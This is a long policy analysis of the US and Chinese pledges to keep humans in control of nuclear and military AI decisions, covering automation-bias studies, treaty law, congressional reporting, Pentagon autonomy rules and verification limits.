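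Yet this may be the most likely of the six to lead to nuclear war. A country that is losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to use the rest while it can. Its leader would make that decision personally, in full compliance with the Lima affirmation. But before that, nobody on the other side would have thought about any one target for more than a few seconds.

Approval at this speed may already have happened in a conventional war. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous Israeli source who described spending about 20 seconds on each human target that the Lavender system had marked in Gaza, often as a "rubber stamp". At that rate, one officer could approve 100 targets in 33 minutes. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that the targeting reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. People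 were involved on either account, so a requirement for human involvement would not have ruled out either practice.

### How often people overrule a faulty machine

Whether an officer's approval amounts to control depends on how often officers catch the machine's mistakes. The best recent military evidence is an experiment by Kahn and colleagues with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. They answered first on their own. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong and varied whether the adviser had "undergone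 extensive testing" or was still in training.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the study. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. This group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China, that Horowitz and Kahn ran for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

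In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials. The public did so in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for factors such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

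This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes an officer's involvement will make a difference, because the cadets usually kept to a correct judgement when a machine contradicted it. But they were no better than the public at accepting good advice, rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, compared with 45.1 per cent for the public. An officer who can refuse a machine's advice may also refuse it when it is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

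The study cannot establish that military training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with 52 per cent for the public, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

The study's design probably made it easier to reject the machine's advice than it would be in a war. Every participant formed an opinion before seeing the advice, whereas an officer who receives a finished target list has no earlier opinion to defend. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that such a list would anchor the officer's judgement to the software's proposal. The comparison of errors also left out the harder rounds, in which participants could not check the advice because a feature was hidden. A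 president who receives a warning of attack may be similarly unable to check it.

Even the cadets' low error rate would let mistakes through on a long list. If an officer had an 8.3 per cent chance of accepting each of ten wrong targets, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 58 per cent. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the experimental rate carries over to real targeting and that the errors are independent.

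The system's reputation matters too. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system identify a thousand targets correctly may barely check the next one.

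Civilian experiments have produced less reassuring results. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 per cent of participants whose AI overstated its confidence noticed. The whole group misused its advice (broadly, by relying on it when they should not have) 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Participants with previous experience of AI were misled 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for those without it.

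These tasks were too different from the West Point one to compare the percentages directly. None of the experiments tested a head of state or a serving commander in a crisis. But in all of them, people sometimes accepted advice they should have rejected, and the results suggest that human involvement helps more when the person knows the task and can check the answer.

Amoroso and colleagues propose a test that fits this evidence. People must be able to assess whether the system's conclusions are true, reach a considered judgement on its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them and filter its advice. Incentives can prevent this even when there is enough time. An operator who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, while one who follows it can blame the software. The Israeli source also described superiors who judged staff by how many targets they produced.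 An officer under that pressure could be involved in every strike and have little practical freedom to stop one.

### Wider or weaker

The Shenzhen understanding can be read as an extension of the Lima affirmation. The Lima readout called for prudence and responsibility in the rest of military AI but did not require a person to do anything in particular there, while Bessent described a human role in conventional war as well. Sullivan had called the Lima agreement an important first step, according to The Public's Radio, a Rhode Island broadcaster. Before the May 2026 summit, Wang's report for the South China Morning Post raised the possibility of more detailed talks on the 2024 understanding.

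A wider rule could do a good deal to prevent nuclear war, because such a war would probably begin with conventional fighting. The commentary site China-US Focus has warned that high-speed combat run with AI could outpace human commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. By the time a president faced the decision that the Lima affirmation covers, software might have removed most of the alternatives. A rule that slowed the earlier stages would leave the president more options.

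But there is little sign that Trump and Xi saw themselves as building on Lima. Bessent did not mention it in the remarks Reuters quoted. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) had proposed extending the pledge to other nuclear powers and having officials work out how to implement and verify it. The Shenzhen understanding also covers conventional force, but as far as anyone knows it does neither of these.

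The less flattering reading is that the standard has dropped from human control to human involvement. In both the false warning and the hurried target list, a person is involved but may prevent nothing. If involvement became the accepted test for nuclear weapons too, a government could automate more of the process and still claim to be honoring the pledge.

But it isn't clear that anyone negotiated the weaker word, "involved". Xi said in Shenzhen that AI should always remain under human control, and nine days earlier Bessent had spoken of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". "Involved" may just be Bessent's summary of the conversation on television. If so, there is less reason to treat it as a deliberate retreat, though it is still the only public wording of the military rule.

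Both readings can be right, because one is about how much military activity the rule covers and the other is about what it requires of people. The leaders had no shared rule on the human role in conventional war before Shenzhen, so even a weak one is an addition. The Lima affirmation on nuclear weapons is stricter and still stands, so a government that keeps both promises has to meet it. American policy has long made a similar distinction, using "control" for nuclear weapons and "judgement" for conventional ones. A practical reason for the difference is that a navy can't have an officer deliberate over every incoming missile, while a president can and should deliberate over a nuclear launch.

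The weaker standard is a step backwards only if it replaces the stronger one, which could happen through careless drafting. If officials put the understanding in writing in Miami, they could repeat the Lima sentence and add a separate one about conventional force. A single sentence requiring human involvement in all major military actions would be tidier, but it would let either government say that involvement is now enough for nuclear weapons too.

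## How binding the two statements are

Neither statement appears to be legally binding. The Lima affirmation is a political commitment, and it is well documented because both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding may also be a political commitment, but only American officials have said that the presidents agreed to it. If American and Chinese officials put the military rule in writing in Miami, they will have to decide whether to make it legally binding.

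### The test for a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the basic rules, defines a treaty as an agreement between states "in written form and governed by international law". A treaty can have any title and can consist of several related documents. China has joined the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law.

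"Governed by international law" is the difficult part of the definition, because it depends on whether the governments meant to create legal rights and duties. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on how to tell. Speaking for its drafting committee, Fife (2026) explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that a clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh the text's other features together. Some members wanted the clause to create a presumption that the text is not binding, but others objected that the rest of the document might contradict the clause.

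The form and wording of the Lima affirmation strongly suggest a political commitment rather than a treaty. Nobody signed the two governments' readouts, and in the White House version the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control", agreeing that this was necessary without expressly promising to do it. Sullivan, briefing reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), called it an "important statement". A lawyer could still argue that it is a treaty, because it exists in writing, the readouts could count as related documents, and neither includes a clause denying legal force.

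The Shenzhen understanding does not meet the definition's "written form" requirement unless there is a text that neither government has published. It could still be legally binding, since the convention accepts that unwritten agreements can bind. But anyone claiming that it is binding would have to prove what Trump and Xi agreed and that they meant to take on legal duties. Bessent's three descriptions of the understanding differ on what was agreed, and none mentions legal duties.

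The US State Department applies a similar test, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). Besides an intention to be bound, it looks for precise language with objective criteria for judging performance. It gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of one too vague to qualify. Bessent's phrase "major military actions" is more concrete but gives no criterion for deciding which actions count. The Lima sentence is more precise about the weapons but leaves "control" undefined.

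### How the World Court has treated informal promises

Governments have sometimes bound themselves without signing a treaty, and have sometimes gone to court over whether they did. Three cases at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, show the extent to which informal statements can be legally binding.

In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and his ministers publicly announced that France would stop these tests, including in a television interview with the defence minister. The Court held that the statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound, even though it had signed nothing and neither Australia nor New Zealand had accepted the promise. The Court added that courts should give a narrow reading to statements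 that limit a state's freedom of action.

Bessent also spoke on television, but the French president had personally made the most important of the French statements, and they concerned a particular activity that other countries could detect. Bessent's words could bind the United States at most, because one government's declaration cannot create duties for another. Whether China is bound would depend on what Xi said, and his published remarks to Trump on human control of AI, such as those in Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026), do not mention armed forces. The Lima affirmation has a stronger case for being binding, since each government published it in its own name. But a court reading it narrowly would probably find that affirming "the need to" do something is not a promise to do it.

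*Aegean Sea* (1978) concerned an unsigned joint communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued directly to the press when they met in Brussels in 1975. It said that the International Court of Justice should resolve their countries' dispute over the seabed. Greece then sued, relying on the communiqué as Turkey's consent. The Court said it knew of "no rule of international law" that would stop a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement, and that whether one was binding depended on its terms and the circumstances. It found that the prime ministers had not committed themselves to letting either country sue alone, so the case failed.

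The Lima readouts are less formal than the Brussels communiqué, a single text in which the leaders "decided" something. The International Court of Justice still found that the communiqué did not entitle Greece to bring its case unilaterally. The Court would have no agreed terms to examine for the Shenzhen understanding.

Qatar had more success with signed minutes. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a record of their talks in Doha. It reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to mediate a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, and allowed the dispute to go to the Court after that. When Qatar sued, Bahrain replied that the minutes merely recorded negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had been willing to sign a "statement recording a political understanding" but not a binding agreement, which Bahrain's constitution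 would not have let him sign.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice rejected, by 15 votes to 1, Bahrain's argument that signed minutes of a meeting were not a binding agreement. The minutes listed commitments that the governments had accepted, and a minister who had signed such a text could not escape them by later saying that he had meant something weaker. Qatar's six-month delay in trying to register the minutes with the UN did not change the result.

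Neither the Lima affirmation nor the Shenzhen understanding is known to have a signed record like this. But if Bessent was describing a set of signed minutes in his interview, and they listed what each military would do, the understanding could be binding even if both presidents thought of it as political. The same risk applies to anything officials sign in Miami and to the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries plan to conclude. Fife noted, citing a case between Somalia and Kenya, that calling a document a memorandum does not settle its status. Officials can avoid the problem by adding a sentence stating that the text is not legally binding.

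### What the president has to tell Congress

An American president can make a political commitment without Congress's approval but may have to tell Congress about it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally covered only binding agreements that the president had not sent to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended it to some non-binding ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wanted the change because lawmakers were seeing less and less of what the executive branch was promising abroad. The U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* (2022) requires at least monthly reports to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and to the relevant committees.

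A non-binding text qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee wrote such a letter seeking the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month.

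The Lima affirmation came after the extension took effect, and it could plausibly count as significant, as a new commitment with a rival nuclear power. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the department generally does not send Congress texts that record the "general outcomes of meetings" between senior officials if they become public within 30 days. The White House published its readout the same day, so the department probably did not have to report the affirmation. The September 2026 outcomes fall under the same exception.

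The answer for Shenzhen depends on whether a text exists. If one does, and it qualifies, the agency that concluded it had 15 days, until 4 December, to send it to the State Department. The department would then have until the end of the month to give it to Congress and about four months after it took effect to publish it. The administration could still use the exception for meeting outcomes if it published the text by 19 December, around the time of the Miami summit.

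If the commitment was only spoken, Congress may never receive anything. The Act requires officials to write down oral agreements that are legally binding, but it has no such rule for non-binding ones. The Congressional Research Service says the Act's definition of non-binding agreements could arguably include oral ones, but that courts might conclude Congress left them out deliberately.

Even a written version might escape reporting, because the Act exempts non-binding texts that officials conclude or carry out under authorities relied on by the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and a letter from a committee chair does not override the exemption. The administration could say that the Pentagon would implement the Shenzhen understanding under its own authority. Lawmakers could reply that Trump made the commitment under his general power to conduct foreign affairs.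 The State Department cited that power for every non-binding text in its published statements through July 2026, including a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy". Evidently, a text is not automatically left out of the reports because its subject is military.

The understanding's absence there would be only modest evidence that no text exists. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department make its reporting more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare has sued over late and missing texts, and in August a federal judge let the case proceed. Reporting the understanding would not make it legally binding either, but it would at least give lawmakers fixed wording to ask commanders about.

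### Four texts compared

The strength of a commitment depends on its legal force, on how easily a government could later deny having made it, and on whether it requires anyone to act by a particular date.

| Text | Who issued the words | Did both sides publish them? | Do the versions match? | Date or new body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima affirmation | The White House and China's foreign ministry, separately | Yes | Almost: one Chinese version has "stressed" for "affirmed" | None |
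| September 2026 AI outcomes | The White House and the Chinese government, separately | Yes | Mostly: "SI" or "AI", and "by" or "in" November | A dialogue, with its next exchange due in November; an incident channel, with no date |
| Shenzhen understanding | Bessent, on television | No published text found | Nothing to compare | None known |
| Declaration toward Peace | Trump, Xi and Putin, jointly | Yes | One joint declaration, with small differences in titles | A nuclear-risk dialogue, with no date |

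The September outcomes have the most practical detail of the four, although they do not mention weapons. Unlike the Lima affirmation, which has no deadline, they named a month for the promised exchange, so outsiders could notice when November ended with no public record of it.

The declaration is the only joint text. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) attributed it to Beijing and Moscow, but the White House posted its own copy less than three hours after the timestamp on Xinhua's version. The American copy calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, and the Chinese copy calls him "President", but this difference has no legal significance.

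A claim that only one government makes is much easier to deny. The Shenzhen understanding has even less documentary support than the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to the name "super intelligence". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) relays that claim, which at least appeared in a fact sheet.

### A treasury secretary announces a military rule

Under the Vienna Convention, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their countries to a treaty without showing special authority, which other ministers normally need. In a 2006 case involving Rwanda, the International Court of Justice accepted that some other ministers might also bind their country by statements within their own field. Bessent's field is finance and sanctions, and he does not command the armed forces, so his interview would be a poor basis for claiming that the United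 States had made a binding promise.

Bessent was reporting a commitment by Trump, however, and Trump plainly had the authority to make one. The greater difficulty is practical, because a television interview does not change American military orders, which run from the president through the defence secretary to commanders. Trump or Hegseth would have to turn the understanding into an order, and Bessent mentioned none in the remarks Reuters quoted. In China, Xi could give the order himself, since he chairs the Central Military Commission.

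Bessent probably made the announcement because he led the AI talks. But his role means that officials who mainly handle tariffs and chip controls are also responsible for the understanding on military AI. If the trade talks broke down, the officials best placed to preserve that understanding would also be parties to the trade dispute.

### Whether political commitments are worth having

Making either statement legally binding would have limited effect. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Governments can also leave treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the one banning its own and Russia's medium-range land-based missiles. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which could take years. In a 2025 submission quoted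 by the Congressional Research Service, the United States defended non-binding texts as a flexible way to record "shared understandings" and "make political commitments".

The best evidence that such statements can work is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which the State Department's regulations use as their example of a text with political but not legal force. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries agreed, among much else, to give at least 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. In 1986 the participants lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted inspections, again without a treaty. The arrangement changed how armies on both sides of the Cold War behaved and outlived the Soviet Union, though it did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine decades later.

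A promise that Xi made to Barack Obama in September 2015 fared worse. Both governments announced that they would not carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also set up regular talks and a hotline. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, although the decline had started before the promise. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the promise, which Beijing denied. By then, the talks had also lapsed.

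Critics of political commitments can fairly call this the closer precedent, since it involved the same two countries and the same Chinese leader. It also had more supporting mechanisms than the Lima affirmation has. A government can quietly abandon such a promise, and its rival may keep planning as if it still held. In a crisis, that could be worse than having no promise if Chinese commanders relaxed because they believed a person had to approve an American attack.

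But other countries could check the promise about military exercises more easily than the one about hacking. An army cannot easily hide 25,000 troops on exercise, so neighbours soon knew whether a government had kept its word. Hackers can hide who they work for. A military can similarly hide whether an officer or a program chose a target, so promises about human control are also hard to check. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on either statement alone.

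The statements can still be useful. An American or Chinese official who opposes automating a launch decision can cite a sentence their president approved, and diplomats can ask the other side to explain a worrying new system. The Lima affirmation serves both purposes because its words are on record in both capitals. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to use. A Chinese diplomat accusing Washington of breaking it would have to quote Bessent's interview, and an American making the same complaint would first have to persuade Beijing that Xi had agreed to it.

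## What each military would have to do and how it could be checked

A government can accuse its rival of breaking a promise only if both have some idea of what the promise requires. Read narrowly, neither the Lima affirmation nor the Shenzhen understanding would require either military to change anything that outsiders know about. Read broadly, Bessent's words would require large changes, particularly in the United States, whose rules allow weapons to choose their own targets. On either reading, each government would struggle to verify whether the other was complying.

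### Nuclear decisions under American rules

Congress put part of the principle into US law a month after Lima. Section 1638 of the defence policy act for 2025, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, declares that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A positive action is one a person must take before a launch can go ahead, so a system that proceeded unless somebody objected would fall short. The section also protects the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The Lima sentence covers neither carrying out an order nor confirming that it is genuine. But Congress wrote the section as a statement of policy, which is weaker than a prohibition.

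The executive branch has since apparently dropped a more explicit rule. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework alongside its memorandum on AI and national security. The framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Its published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex within 90 days that may mention them.

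A month earlier, the administration had told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and there is no sign that it has withdrawn that promise. The rescission was probably meant to clear away Biden's AI rules in general. Still, a Chinese official comparing the documents would see that an explicit instruction to American agencies had apparently gone, leaving only statements of policy.

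The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make the US commitment firmer by writing a rule very close to the Lima pledge into law. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, so software could still choose targets for a president to approve.

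### China's no-first-use policy and launch on warning

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. The United States has no equivalent policy. China's promise limits when its leaders may use nuclear weapons, but not who or what makes the decision. A machine that launched them automatically after detecting nuclear explosions on Chinese soil would be consistent with that promise but would violate the affirmation Xi made in Lima, so the affirmation added to existing Chinese policy.

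For decades the older policy also gave Chinese leaders plenty of time to decide, because China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating. This has been changing. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, allowed for firing once China had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way but before they landed. The Pentagon calls this "early warning counterstrike". It reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 solid-fuel missiles into its new silos. Crews can launch such missiles quickly, and an enemy can destroy the missiles in their silos if the crews wait.

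The textbook treats launch on warning as compatible with no first use, because the enemy has already fired. But if Chinese satellites mistook something else for an attack, China would use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

Once a Chinese command centre received an alert of an intercontinental missile, China would have about 26 minutes before impact to confirm the attack, brief its leaders, decide how to respond, and get the order to the crews. It would have far less time if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

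To honour the Lima affirmation, China would at a minimum have to ensure that every nuclear order passes through someone with the authority to refuse it, even after an attack has killed senior leaders. It may well do so already, since the Communist Party guards its control of nuclear weapons closely. That person would have more real control if China kept the option of waiting for a second source of evidence, but the affirmation doesn't require this.

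### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule for conventional war is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

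The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the forces receive them. An official told reporters when the 2023 version came out that it does not ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or ask an operator for instructions. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden attacks don't need a review, and the directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities.

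A swarm of drones that hunted ships in a strait for an hour could therefore pass an American review, and the Pentagon could meet Bessent's "launched" version without changing anything. To meet his "any military decisions" version, it would have to rewrite the directive to require that a person approve every target, and decide how to treat defences that have only seconds to fire.

Officials would probably reply that they already comply. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a NOTUS news report from the summer of 2026, quotes a defence official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That phrase is close to Bessent's "major military actions", and the official used it months before Shenzhen. The official also cited the directive as support, but the directive does not require a human in the loop. Under it, a commander could exercise an "appropriate"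 level of judgement before launch and none afterwards.

Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version has surfaced, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order that he worried a hurried rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less concerned because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

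Trump's memorandum gives some support to both. It requires AI systems to be reliable and "controllable", but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a person who supervises the system ("on the loop") rather than one who must approve its actions ("in the loop"). If the Pentagon built the new directive around this definition, it could comply with Bessent's "involved" but might have trouble with "not autonomous".

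There is no sign yet that the Shenzhen understanding has affected American plans. Ten days after Bessent's interview, the officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command issued a one-page timetable, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and deliver "persistent combat power". The quoted mission doesn't mention human control, which is not surprising in such a short statement. The timetable also called for guidance to the forces by 4 December, which could have included an instruction from Trump about major military actions. That guidance has not become public.

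### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who sets limits on military AI. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to make AI companies accept any lawful use of their models, the Arms Control Association reported. The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but the company would not allow it to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

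The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Briefly's news summary *Democrats drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings that spring were mixed.

The Pentagon's position was less alarming than Human Rights Watch suggested. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said during the dispute that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The second point is serious because a military cannot plan around software that a supplier might switch off during a war. CSIS's policy paper *Defining Autonomy* argues on similar grounds that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones, so that no chief executive can control it. Anthropic replied that the best models were still too unreliable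 to run weapons without people.

The outcome leaves human control almost entirely to the government's own rules. Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That protection would therefore weaken if the Pentagon loosened Directive 3000.09.

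The quarrel removed a possible source of reassurance for China. A supplier with contractual limits might have noticed and objected if the military began using its model to attack without approval. The supplier would have been a poor monitor, since companies see little of what happens on classified networks, but it would have been outside the chain of command.

### What Congress might add

Congress could write the rules into law so that a defence secretary could not quietly relax them. Under the Senate committee's draft, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them and a fail-safe that returns them to manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the provisions, championed by Senator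 Mark Kelly, would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of people from attack decisions.

As far as its content is known, the draft would not turn the Shenzhen understanding into law, because it has no special rule for "major" actions. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons. NOTUS noted that it does not specify what human judgement should involve. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

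The House committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon. But it would go further in one respect, by extending Directive 3000.09 to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change". The directive would then cover systems like Maven, which recommend targets but don't fire weapons themselves. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

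### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The nearest thing is a pair of papers it submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in 2018 and 2022. The second divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It lists five features of the unacceptable kind:

- It is lethal.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
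- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

On the usual reading, China considers a weapon unacceptable only if it meets all five criteria. That rules out almost nothing, because few commanders would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that killed indiscriminately. Under that reading, a drone that searches a coast for enemy radars and attacks them by itself would be acceptable if its crew could call it back and its software didn't change.

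The paper does say that acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. The 2025 white paper also calls for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. These statements are stricter than the definition and closer to what Xi told Trump. To put them into practice, China would have to issue rules to its own forces, and if it has issued any, it has kept them secret.

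Bessent's "launched" version would therefore require nothing new of China. But a rule that people must take part in any decision to attack would forbid weapons that China accepts in its 2022 paper.

### AI in the People's Liberation Army

Outsiders learn about AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, mostly from contract notices, patents, research papers and parades. China's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout sensing, planning and attack. Researchers at Georgetown University later counted more than 2,800 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. These contracts show a broad effort, but they seldom reveal whether a system works or which units have it.

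Some of the work is on decision support, which the two wordings treat very differently. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers said the system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

There is reason to think the PLA would resist handing major decisions to AI. The Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces and places political officers beside military commanders partly for that purpose. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described a "virtual commander" that researchers at a PLA college had built. They confined it to laboratory war simulations because party rules reserve command for people.

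But Chinese leaders who doubt their officers might prefer a machine's recommendation and expect officers to follow it. Chinese military writers complain that some officers cannot judge a situation, make decisions or handle surprises, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Under that arrangement, a person would still be involved and the party would still be in charge, but the officer who saw the target would have little say.

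### The military AI summits

The two governments have also taken positions at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Declaration of 20 principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

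The text from The Hague was general enough for both countries to accept. The Seoul text was more detailed and included the sentence on nuclear weapons, which China may have objected to. China's foreign ministry gave no specific reason and said the country would stay open and constructive. China also prefers to negotiate such matters at the UN, where Western governments have less control over the drafting.

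In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, Reuters reported. It affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command, testing and training. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate. Neither the United States nor China seems to have explained in any detail why it didn't endorse the declaration. The American decision fits the administration's dislike of anything resembling global governance of AI, since the principles are close to what the Pentagon says it already does.

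### Why missiles are easier to check

Arms control agreements usually limit large objects that inspectors can count and governments can't easily hide. A missile silo takes months to build, and American researchers found China's new silo fields in commercial satellite photographs in 2021. New START also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which Russian and American officers visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles.

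Photographs cannot show whether a weapon is under human control. CSIS points out that the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what the operator does after switching it on, not by what it is made of. The same drone can wait for approval to attack in one mode and attack without it in another. An inspection of its software would not reveal later updates.

Neither military would allow a proper examination of its software. Code that recognises ships, for example, would show a rival how to disguise its ships, which would help it win a war. Even full access would not settle much, because inspectors cannot easily tell from the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained AI model how it will behave in a new situation.

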